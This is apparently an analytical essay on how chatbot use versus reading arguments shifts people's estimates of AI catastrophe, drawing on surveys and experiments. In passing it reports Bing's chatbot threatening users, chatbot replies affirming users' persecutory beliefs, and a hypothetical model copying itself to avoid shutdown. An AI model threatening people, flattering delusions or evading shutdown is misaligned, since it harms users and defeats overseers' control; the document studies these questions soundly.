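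A chat could also change someone's conditional estimate, meaning how likely they think catastrophe is if very capable AI is built. They might find the model unexpectedly persuasive and conclude that a stronger one would be hard to control, or think that faster progress leaves less time for safety work. If they raised this estimate from 10% to 15% and their estimate of the chance of very capable AI from 50% to 80%, their overall estimate of catastrophe would rise from 5% to 12%. A survey that asked only for the overall estimate could not show which of the two beliefs had changed.

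A reader who trusts a report of what a model can do should change their estimate of AI risk as much as someone who sees the model do it in a chat. Using the model should have a larger effect only on people who had not read such reports, had not believed them, or had not understood what they meant.

### A rare alarming reply

In February 2023, Microsoft gave early users access to a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Little more than a week later, Prakash (2023) reported in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* that users were finding the chatbot moody. Some of its replies were threatening, and the blogger Simon Willison collected examples in a post titled with a quotation from one of them, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could confuse the model, and it limited each session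 to five exchanges.

Before the limit, only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. If the strange replies came only from conversations that long, and every user was equally likely to have one, a person with ten conversations had about a 90% chance of never being at risk. But some people have long conversations much more often than others, so an even larger share of users would never have had a conversation that long.

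In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of bad reply. They searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming an elaborate belief that others were persecuting the user. The most common severe risk was to users' beliefs, and it appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. The following table assumes a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, spread evenly across users.

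| Conversations | Chance of never seeing such a reply | Rate as it appears to someone who sees exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 10% (100 times the true rate) |
| 162 | 85% | 0.6% (6 times) |
| 500 | 61% | 0.2% (twice) |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 0.02% (one-fifth) |

Small samples produce the same imbalance in the laboratory. Most light users have no reason to think alarming replies exist, while a few greatly overestimate how common they are. Only very heavy users are likely to see enough of them to judge the rate. The rare-events claim therefore predicts that most users will act as if these replies hardly matter and that a small minority will overreact.

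Some failures are too rare for even the heaviest user to encounter. OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million conversations and still could not expect to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It notes that a test of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million. The chance of missing it is about 90%.

Users also have to recognize a bad reply as bad. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion than to the average conversation. For example, a user who believes they are being persecuted may be pleased when a chatbot agrees, and so see a rare failure without being alarmed by it.

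Even users who recognize a chatbot's threat as a threat may draw opposite conclusions from the fact that nothing happened afterwards. Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin studied near misses in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, using examples such as hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took more risks. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to take precautions. Chatbot users could likewise conclude that such threats are empty, or that this one was harmless only because the model lacked the power to carry it out.

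If the threat frightens someone into giving up chatbots, the hot-stove effect could preserve their bad impression. If they instead keep using one for work, hundreds of ordinary chats may gradually weaken that impression, as safe trips seem to have done for the young drivers after a collision.

Most people who knew about Bing's threats had read about them. Willison's page alone had over a million visitors. These readers had a description of a rare event, usually without any indication of its rate, and people in the experiments who read such descriptions tend to give rare events too much weight. *Media Exposure, Disaster Experience, and Risk Perception of Rural Households*, a study of earthquake risk in rural China, notes that people who have never lived through a disaster rely on outside information, which may magnify the risk they perceive. So the threats should have worried people who only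 read about them more than people who used Bing and never received one.

A full transcript or a video of a conversation is harder to classify as description or experience, since it lets people watch events unfold as the user saw them. Hertwig and Wulff consider it an open question how closely such second-hand experience resembles personal experience.

### Which parts of the 2023 claim the gap supports

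The description–experience gap supports the claim that use and text can affect people's estimates differently, but not that use moves them more. It can explain strong alarm in a user only if that user happened to receive a disturbing reply.

The broader finding that experience is influential somewhat supports the idea that a chat can outweigh text a person has already read. Hertwig and Wulff cite a review of natural hazards which concluded that personal experience strongly affects how people perceive risk. *Media Exposure, Disaster Experience, and Risk Perception of Rural Households* cites a field study in which people who had experienced landslides rated them as more probable. But those people, unlike chatbot users, had lived through the hazard they were judging.

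Neither the gap nor the broader finding explains why estimates of AI risk should rise after ordinary, successful chats. Such a rise would depend on what people infer about future AI from a competent answer. The experiments also don't support the comparison between a few hours of use and years of reading, because none of them compared experience with texts that people had studied for years.

Some of the effect people attribute to using AI may come from concreteness, which text can also provide. Carlsmith had a similar gut reaction to a paper about 25 artificial characters who live in a simulated town and organize a party. After reading the beginning and looking at a picture, he felt more inclined to believe he might be living in a simulation. He had not used the system, and he had already expected researchers to build something like it.

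### Predictions for different groups

The three readings make different predictions for people who have used AI a little, people who use it constantly, and people who have read the arguments for years and then start using it.

| What a chat samples | Light users | Heavy users | Long-time readers who start using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Estimates fall, mostly over the first few chats | Estimates are lowest | Estimates fall as safe chats weaken the effect of the arguments |
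| Capability | Estimates rise if the model is better than they expected | Little further change until a better model appears | Little change if they already expected very capable AI |
| Rare alarming replies | Nearly all are unaffected and a few become very worried | More have seen one, but they have a better idea of how rare it is | Ordinary chats may calm those who had read alarming reports |

Comparing light and heavy users would not be enough to test these predictions, because people who worry less about AI may use it more. A better study would randomly assign people to use a model or read about it, and ask them to estimate AI risk before and afterwards. It would also ask how likely they think very capable AI is, and how likely a catastrophe would be if someone built it. If capability evidence explains a rise in estimated risk, people should think very capable AI is more likely, but their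 estimate of the chance of catastrophe if it is built should stay the same. If alarming replies explain the rise, the average may hide the effect, so researchers would need to look for a few large increases among many people whose estimates barely changed.

The most useful test would be of long-time readers who already expected very capable AI. After ordinary chats, their estimates of AI risk should fall if they treat the chats as safe draws, and should hardly change if they treat them as evidence of capability. If their estimates rose sharply without a disturbing reply or a surprise about what the model could do, none of the three readings would explain it, and the rise would be the clearest evidence that direct contact has its own effect.

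## How far arguments have moved estimates of AI catastrophe

The claim that a few hours with a chatbot outweigh years of reading depends on reading having little effect. Several researchers have tested this assumption by asking people how likely an AI catastrophe is, giving them arguments in writing or in person, and asking again. The changes range from almost nothing among experienced forecasters to 12 percentage points among newcomers at a public talk.

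### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which it offered people money to persuade each other about threats to humanity. The participants were 80 superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. According to a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, the tournament had four stages, in which participants made their own forecasts and refined them in teams. Each team wrote up its members' main arguments.

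The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts made in 2022, so for the distant questions it asked participants to predict what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and scored them on those predictions. It also gave prizes for good written explanations.

The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a disaster in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that few people had changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

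In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions where nobody could soon prove them wrong. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk gave unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Short-term accuracy has not shown which side should have changed its estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

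The tournament may also have involved less real argument than its four months suggest. In comments on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details in the meantime. Another doubted that written comment threads were suitable for such complex topics. A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

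Even good arguments can leave an estimate unchanged if they push in opposite directions. Participants in the tournament heard both sides, whereas someone who spends years reading about why AI is dangerous may mostly hear one. The tournament is therefore better evidence about the effect of debate than about the effect of years of one-sided reading.

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Few could have had much experience using a capable chatbot, so the results can't show whether use would have moved them more. But a survey after the tournament gives some idea of how far evidence of capability could have shifted their forecasts. Respondents estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrived by 2070. Under that condition, the superforecasters'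 median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. These figures suggest that a superforecaster convinced by a chatbot that such AI was coming would still have been less worried than the experts were to begin with.

### Eight weeks of argument after GPT-4

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments for AI risk. A smaller project makes this explanation less likely. In April and May 2023, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which it asked 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI to work out why they disagreed and what would change their minds. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues say they chose the sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, from tournament participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The concerned group were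 AI safety researchers and other specialists whom they expected to give estimates above 10%.

The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and related material on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they tried to summarize each other's views.

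The table shows their estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not move as a group in either direction. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but they mostly did not credit the sceptics for the change. Three said that governments or the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected, and one of them went from 60% to 30%.

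That public response followed the release of GPT-4, after which Carlsmith saw people become more worried. Some people who were already worried found the aftermath reassuring. Their stated reasons were about politics and public opinion, which they could have followed without using a chatbot.

Participants could summarize the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why they continued to disagree. They also agreed about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Suppose a sceptic holds the median sceptic's estimates of 90% for AI this powerful and 0.12% for catastrophe, and thinks that only such AI could cause a catastrophe. Becoming certain that it was coming would raise their estimate of catastrophe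 to about 0.13%, unless they also came to expect it sooner. Competent answers from a chatbot could therefore do very little to worry such a person.

The sceptics were generally unpersuaded by theoretical arguments, but they expected to raise their estimates if METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group found that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The concerned group expected to be less worried if no one found this by 2030.

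Even so, the expected changes were modest. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer to the METR question would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Their example of a fairly informative question involves a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and sees a 20% chance of some worrying event by 2030. The sceptic's estimate would rise to 3.37% if the event happened and fall to 0.41% if it did not.

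The sceptics' preference for demonstrations was a preference for observed behaviour over theory. This differs from preferring experience to description, because they would learn about a METR finding by reading a report. They were also predicting their own reactions, and people can be wrong about what would persuade them.

Small changes in belief are common when committed opponents work together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in these collaborations reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and most of the rest said it was complicated. The institute also selected its participants because they disagreed strongly, which may have favoured people with settled views.

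### An hour at Harvard

A Harvard audience's estimates moved further in about an hour. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Roughly 180 people came, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after the event.

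In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report that the mean estimate rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times. Those who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
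| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The median rose from 50% to 70%, but largely because of the answer format. People chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range as the estimate. Someone who went from 59% to 61% would move from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range and count as having risen 20 points.

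There are better reasons to be cautious about the result. Soares was both the speaker at the event and the person measuring its effect. The audience had chosen to attend and was already very worried. By comparison, AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2%, although that question did not ask them to assume unimpeded development. Without a control group, nobody can tell how many people would have changed their answer anyway, or felt they ought to give a higher number after hearing the talk. People also rated their prior familiarity only after the event, so those surprised by the talk may have been more inclined to say they had known little.

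Another audience, which heard advocates on both sides, barely changed its opinion. At a Munk Debate in June 2023, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against them. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Only 3% had changed their opinions by the end (Munk Debates, 2023). The two events are hard to compare because a yes-or-no vote misses anyone who became more or less worried without switching sides. Still, the Harvard event had no second expert to argue the opposite case.

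### Experiments with written arguments

Assigning texts at random lets researchers separate the effect of an argument from differences in who chooses to read it. In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander did this with more than 3,000 readers and published the results on Slate Star Codex as *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. The last digit of each reader's birth date determined which of five essays they read. Four were about AI risk, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation.

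Readers' concern about AI risk rose by an average of 0.5 on a ten-point scale, and all four AI essays had about the same effect. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. Readers' rating of how likely humans were to build human-level AI by 2100 hardly changed, from 5.7 to 5.9, while their rating of how likely a superintelligent AI was to turn hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8. So the essays seem to have affected beliefs about how dangerous such AI would be at least as much as beliefs about whether it would be built.

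*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes a 2024 poll of about 500 Americans by the research group AI Impacts, which asked for probabilities rather than ratings. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or serious disempowerment if humanity developed it. They then read one short argument and answered again. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%. One in five participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the rest did not change it.

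Some of this movement was probably noise. AI Impacts included a control text that it presented as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the text said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the worst at raising estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven texts. In an earlier, smaller round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. The worst-performing argument was that experts are worried. It mentioned experts who gave a 5% chance of extinction, and one reader suggested that this figure may have lowered participants' estimates, since the median participant had started at 11%.

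Longer or more emotional texts can have a clearer effect. In a master's dissertation at Oxford, a student who posts as Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about AI risk. Among those who read an article written to arouse fear, 9% rated the existential risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. A more hopeful article raised perceived risk less. In experiments at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*) found that even headlines about existential danger made people more concerned about catastrophic risks. Neuroscience News reported that the participants remained much more worried about AI's immediate harms.

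In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms affects readers, and found little sign that it does. But they also gave one group excerpts from three articles about severe risks from AI, to check that a single reading session could change views at all. On average, the 97 people in this group came to see AI's effect on society less favourably. The data were more than 147,000 times as probable under the hypothesis that their average answer had changed as under the hypothesis that it had not.

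These readers also had less confidence in safety testing afterwards, although the questions about it differed before and after, which may have affected the result. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their views about humans losing control of AI changed. Hou and colleagues did not ask for the probability of extinction, so their experiment shows that alarming articles can change opinions about AI, but not whether they change catastrophe estimates.

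The way researchers measure a change can matter more than the material people see. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a small pilot in which 79% of people reported feeling more concerned after about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks. AI Impacts asked people for a numerical estimate twice and found that only 20% raised theirs. The two groups saw different material, but people may also report a change out of politeness, or because the question prompts them to.

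The format of a probability question can have an even larger effect, far exceeding that of any argument in these studies. A reader of the persuasion tournament's results noted that, in a survey of the public, people who stated extinction risks as odds gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the researchers too.

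### Whether arguments work mainly on first hearing

An argument may change someone's estimate the first time they hear it and have little effect after that. This would be reasonable, since hearing the same argument again gives them no new evidence. It would also make the effect of later experience look stronger than it is.

Suppose someone starts with a catastrophe estimate of 5% and reads an argument for catastrophe to which they assign a likelihood ratio of 3. Their estimate rises to 13.6%. They spend the next five years reading versions of the same argument, and their estimate doesn't change. Then they use a new model and see something to which they assign a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of catastrophe, which raises their estimate to 19.1%. A researcher who surveyed them only during those five years and after they used the model would conclude that reading had no effect and that use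 added 5.5 points. In fact, the argument was the stronger evidence and had added 8.6 points when they first read it.

The Harvard results fit this explanation, since newcomers raised their estimates most and self-described experts did not raise theirs. People at every level of familiarity had started with similar estimates, so the experts had about as much room to rise as the newcomers. The same explanation may account for some of the stubbornness in the persuasion tournament. About 42% of the experts there had attended an effective altruism meetup, where AI risk is a common topic, so many of them had probably already heard the main arguments.

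But the similar starting estimates at Harvard are also a problem for the explanation. If a first hearing raises people's estimates and the effect lasts, those who had heard a lot about AI risk should have arrived more worried than those who had heard a little. Newcomers who choose to attend such a talk may already be unusually worried, or the effect of a first hearing may fade, as part of it did within a month in Alexander's experiment.

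*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. The arguments may persuade people who hear them, or people who are already concerned may go looking for the arguments.

Alexander's experiment is the most direct randomized comparison, and it gives the explanation little support. Concern rose by 0.8 points among the roughly 1,000 readers who had only a little familiarity with AI risk, and by 0.5 points overall, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Readers who already knew the subject still changed their views. The Americans polled by AI Impacts, many of whom had presumably never studied these arguments, changed theirs very little, though each read only one short text.

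The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration don't fit the explanation either. Their estimates were around 0.1% after the tournament and stayed almost unchanged after another 80 hours of work. Unless their estimates had started even lower, the arguments had no large early effect on them that a later survey could miss. If hands-on use then raised a sceptic's estimate substantially, we could fairly conclude that use had changed their mind when years of argument had not. The same comparison would underrate reading for someone whom the arguments convinced long ago, because it would leave out that earlier change.

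Researchers would also need to know what the person and the chatbot discussed. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which people discussed a conspiracy theory with a language model that answered with evidence tailored to their beliefs. Their belief in the theory fell substantially, and the effect lasted. Someone who asks a chatbot whether AI is dangerous may likewise get a written argument that answers their particular doubts better than any essay has. If their estimate then changes, the argument may be the cause, even though they encountered it while using AI.

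## How far using AI has moved estimates

The experiments closest to a randomized test of hands-on use measured beliefs other than worry, mainly trust in AI. Most of the evidence about worry comes from surveys of people who had chosen for themselves how much to use AI.

### Experiments with chatbots

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), some participants had eight exchanges with a chatbot that asked them personal questions about how they make decisions, while others went straight to the main task. Both groups then made a choice and rated how accurately an AI, or a random wheel, would have predicted it. Comparing the groups can show how a short conversation affects people's faith in AI predictions, but not how it affects their beliefs about how dangerous AI is.

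*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes studies in which people rated their general trust in AI before and after talking to a language model. The model tried to change their views on a topic over at least three exchanges. Everyone had this conversation, but only a randomly chosen group read a warning first. The studies can therefore show how the warning affected trust, but not how the conversation did.

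*Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool that warns people about risks while they use a chatbot. After using it, participants thought the chatbot's answers were less consistently correct. When asked about conversations without the tool, 27 of 45 participants described being more cautious, checking answers more closely or trusting them less. Yet their overall trust in chatbots fell by only 0.07 points, which could easily be chance. People can apparently find more fault with particular answers without changing their general view of the technology. Similarly, someone might notice a worrying answer without changing their estimate of the risk of catastrophe. But the study was small, and the warnings were themselves text, so it did not test use alone.

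None of these experiments measured a catastrophe estimate, although researchers could do so by adding one question to the trust studies.

### Users and non-users

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026. Non-users had not used AI in the past month, light users had used it up to a few times, and heavy users had used it many times or almost every day. The table shows how many in each group expected AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years.

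| Expected effect on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users were much less negative about AI's overall effect, but just as negative about jobs and privacy. The survey had no question about extinction.

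Anthropic (2026) did find a difference on jobs when it surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. Of those who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. The two surveys need not conflict, because Anthropic asked people which harms concerned them personally, while Annenberg asked about the effect on employment in general. A programmer who uses AI every day may expect it to eliminate many jobs and still feel safe in their own.

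Anthropic also looked at the roughly 6% of Americans who used AI daily both at work and in private life. They were less worried than the general public about every harm on a list of 20, including AI "going rogue". This is the closest any of these surveys comes to comparing heavy users' worry about catastrophe with other people's, although a system could go rogue without killing anyone. Anthropic does not say how much less worried the daily users were.

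Pollsters who asked directly about extinction reported results for the public as a whole. In spring 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned. In The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% of 3,008 registered voters said that extinction because of AI was likely. A person can be concerned about something they consider unlikely, so these figures don't show that worry fell. Only 6% of the voters in 2026 named AI as one of their two most important issues, so most of those who said extinction was likely did not treat it as a priority, like the students who overestimated a rare loss and gambled anyway.

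In *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people in the United States how likely chatbots were to produce false, biased, offensive or threatening output. More frequent users thought these risks were lower. The researchers deliberately left out large-scale harms, which people can't observe in a single conversation, so the survey doesn't show how use relates to estimates of catastrophe.

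### Why these comparisons do not show cause

These differences may exist because people who worry less about AI use it more. Nearly two-thirds of the daily users in Anthropic's survey called themselves early adopters of new technology, compared with 30% of the public. Anthropic thinks this outlook probably explains why the daily users worried less.

Annenberg's results on medicine also suggest a general difference in outlook between heavy users and non-users. In an earlier survey from February and March 2026, 72% of heavy users expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, compared with 31% of non-users. Hardly anyone learns by using a chatbot whether AI will help discover new treatments. But use could explain part of the large difference between the two groups on education, because a user who has learned something from a chatbot has some relevant experience.

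Age does not seem to explain why heavy users are more positive. Among people under 30, 47% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, and 15% had not used it in the past month. Among people aged 65 or over, the figures were 30% and 34%. If young people use AI more and also dislike it more, comparing people of the same age should make the difference between heavy users and non-users larger.

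Following the same people over time would be more informative. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both surveys, so its researchers could check whether those who began using AI more also became less negative, but they report only the change for the whole group. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country fell by 1.4 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Over the same four months, these people's opposition to new data centres in their area rose by about 12 points, so their opinions were not fixed.

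National trends are even harder to interpret. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults used chatbots, up from a third in 2024. A separate Pew survey in June 2026 found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, almost the same as 50% a year earlier (Pew Research Center, 2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans' views of AI worsened as they used it more.

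These trends don't rule out that using AI reassures people, because the effect could be too small to see in them. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of non-users and about 35% of all users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country. Even if use caused the whole difference, an increase in users from a third of adults to half would lower the national figure by only about 3 points, which a few months of bad news could easily cancel out.

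### Which predictions for light and heavy users fit

If people count each of their chats as a sample in which nothing went wrong, they should worry less as they use AI more. The surveys match the direction of this prediction. Heavy users were the least negative group in both of Annenberg's surveys and the least worried in Anthropic's. But the same pattern would appear if people who were less worried to begin with chose to use AI more, so the surveys only weakly support the prediction.

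The description–experience gap also predicts that most of the fall should come with the first few chats. In Annenberg's summer survey, light users were 14 points less negative than non-users, and heavy users were another 11 points lower. But in the spring survey, 46% of non-users and 47% of light users expected a negative effect, compared with 34% of heavy users. So the difference between non-users and light users, which should have been the largest, appeared in only one of the two surveys. Non-users were also a small group, with a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, and nearly a quarter of them were unsure in the spring.

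Most users have chatted many times without noticing a leak, which should arguably have reassured them about privacy as well. Yet heavy users were as negative about privacy as everyone else. Perhaps they don't expect to notice when a company misuses their data, in which case they are right not to be reassured by having noticed nothing.

Group figures like these are a poor test of the prediction that alarming replies leave most users unaffected but make a few very worried. Tolsdorf and colleagues' result fits the idea that heavy users have a better sense of how rare such replies are, but it could also arise because people who expect offensive or threatening answers use chatbots less.

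### Stronger AI without a higher estimate

The third possibility is that people learn from chats what AI can do, so those who see its abilities at first hand should expect more from it and may worry more. There is some evidence of this for jobs. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found that the Claude users who reported the largest gains in speed were more concerned about losing jobs to AI. Daily users at work may therefore worry less than non-users, even if the users who find AI most powerful worry more than other users. But the users with the largest gains may work in occupations where AI can do more of the job, which would give them good reason to worry whatever they had learned from using it.

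The difference in expectations is much larger between Anthropic's employees and the US public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of responding staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. According to the Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 employees and 10,980 members of the public took part in August 2026. The two groups gave similar answers about what AI could already do.

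Among people who used AI at work, 59% of the staff said that a task took a quarter of the usual time or less with it, compared with 26% of the public. Sacher and colleagues suggest that the two groups differ in their experience of what AI can do rather than in their theories of the labour market. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

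This resembles the case in which use raises a person's estimate of how likely very capable AI is but leaves their conditional estimate unchanged. But it is only a comparison between groups, and people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, where they also hear colleagues' forecasts and have a financial interest in success. The questions Sacher and colleagues report are about capabilities and the economy, so we can't infer from the staff's higher expectations whether they gave higher catastrophe estimates.

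Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts most people, who find AI only modestly useful, with the many builders and obsessive users who worry that it could destroy humanity. This is a journalistic impression, not a measurement, and it differs from what Anthropic found among daily users. Both could be right, because people who build AI are a tiny share of daily users, and some builders chose the work because they already thought AI was dangerous.

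AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and again in October 2023. In the first survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2060. In the second, that date was 2047. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, was 5% in both surveys.

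Between the two surveys, researchers got much better chatbots to use and a lot of new material to read. Together these may have moved the expected date 13 years earlier, but the median extinction estimate didn't change. One reason could be that the extinction question had no deadline. A researcher who was sure that such machines would arrive eventually could expect them sooner without thinking extinction more likely, unless the shorter time made safety work harder. However, the surveys drew different sets of respondents, and a median can stay at a round number like 5% while many individual estimates change.

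A more recent survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked 264 experts and superforecasters in summer 2025, and the same people again in April and May 2026, to forecast AI's impact by 2040. The scale put electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

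A higher level on this scale means a larger impact, which could be good or bad. In the 2026 survey, about 70% of the superforecasters and 58% of the experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. The superforecasters, who had raised their expectations of AI the most, were also the most optimistic about it. The institute did not report a new extinction estimate with these results, and it did not separate what panelists had learned by using AI from what they had learned by reading.

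The panel also forecast the arrival of AI that could outperform leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100. Assuming it would, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Even very impressive chats with AI could raise that 80% to at most 100%. If a typical panelist's estimates of the chance of catastrophe with and without such AI stayed the same, their overall estimate could rise by at most a quarter, for example from 4% to 5%.

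### What else happened in 2023

People who used GPT-4 in the spring of 2023 were also hearing many warnings about AI. Eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known AI researchers, left Google to speak freely about the risks. Fortune (2026) reports that he had come to expect general AI much sooner than he once had and put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20%. At the end of that month, hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

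These warnings quickly reached people who had no special interest in AI. On 14 April, Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 US adults about a pause in research and the chance of extinction within 10 and 50 years. That same spring, YouGov found that 46% of respondents were concerned about extinction. According to Pew, only about a third of US adults used chatbots in 2024. Unless more people had used them the year before, at least some of those who told YouGov they were concerned had never tried one. Their concern must have come from somewhere else, although the poll doesn't show whether it had grown since GPT-4 came out.

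News and use also influence each other. Someone who reads that Hinton has resigned may open a chatbot to see what worried him and interpret an ordinary competent answer as a sign of danger. If a researcher asked what had changed their mind, this person would probably mention the chatbot, because using it was more recent and more personal.

The alarm that spread in September 2026 depended more clearly on text. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, published a resignation post. Many people then learned that AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or higher. Millions of them had probably already used a chatbot, but their sudden alarm followed the news that experts were worried. An unfamiliar description can apparently have a large effect even on people who already have plenty of experience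 with AI.

### An incident involving OpenAI agents and Hugging Face

A personal account from 2026, *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, nearly fits the pattern Carlsmith described. Its author had read arguments about AI risk for years and worked for an AI safety organization. They had found Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster intellectually convincing but not very real, and later came to prefer more moderate views. Before the incident, they put the chance of catastrophe between 5% and 15%, "purely in a kind of emotional vibes way".

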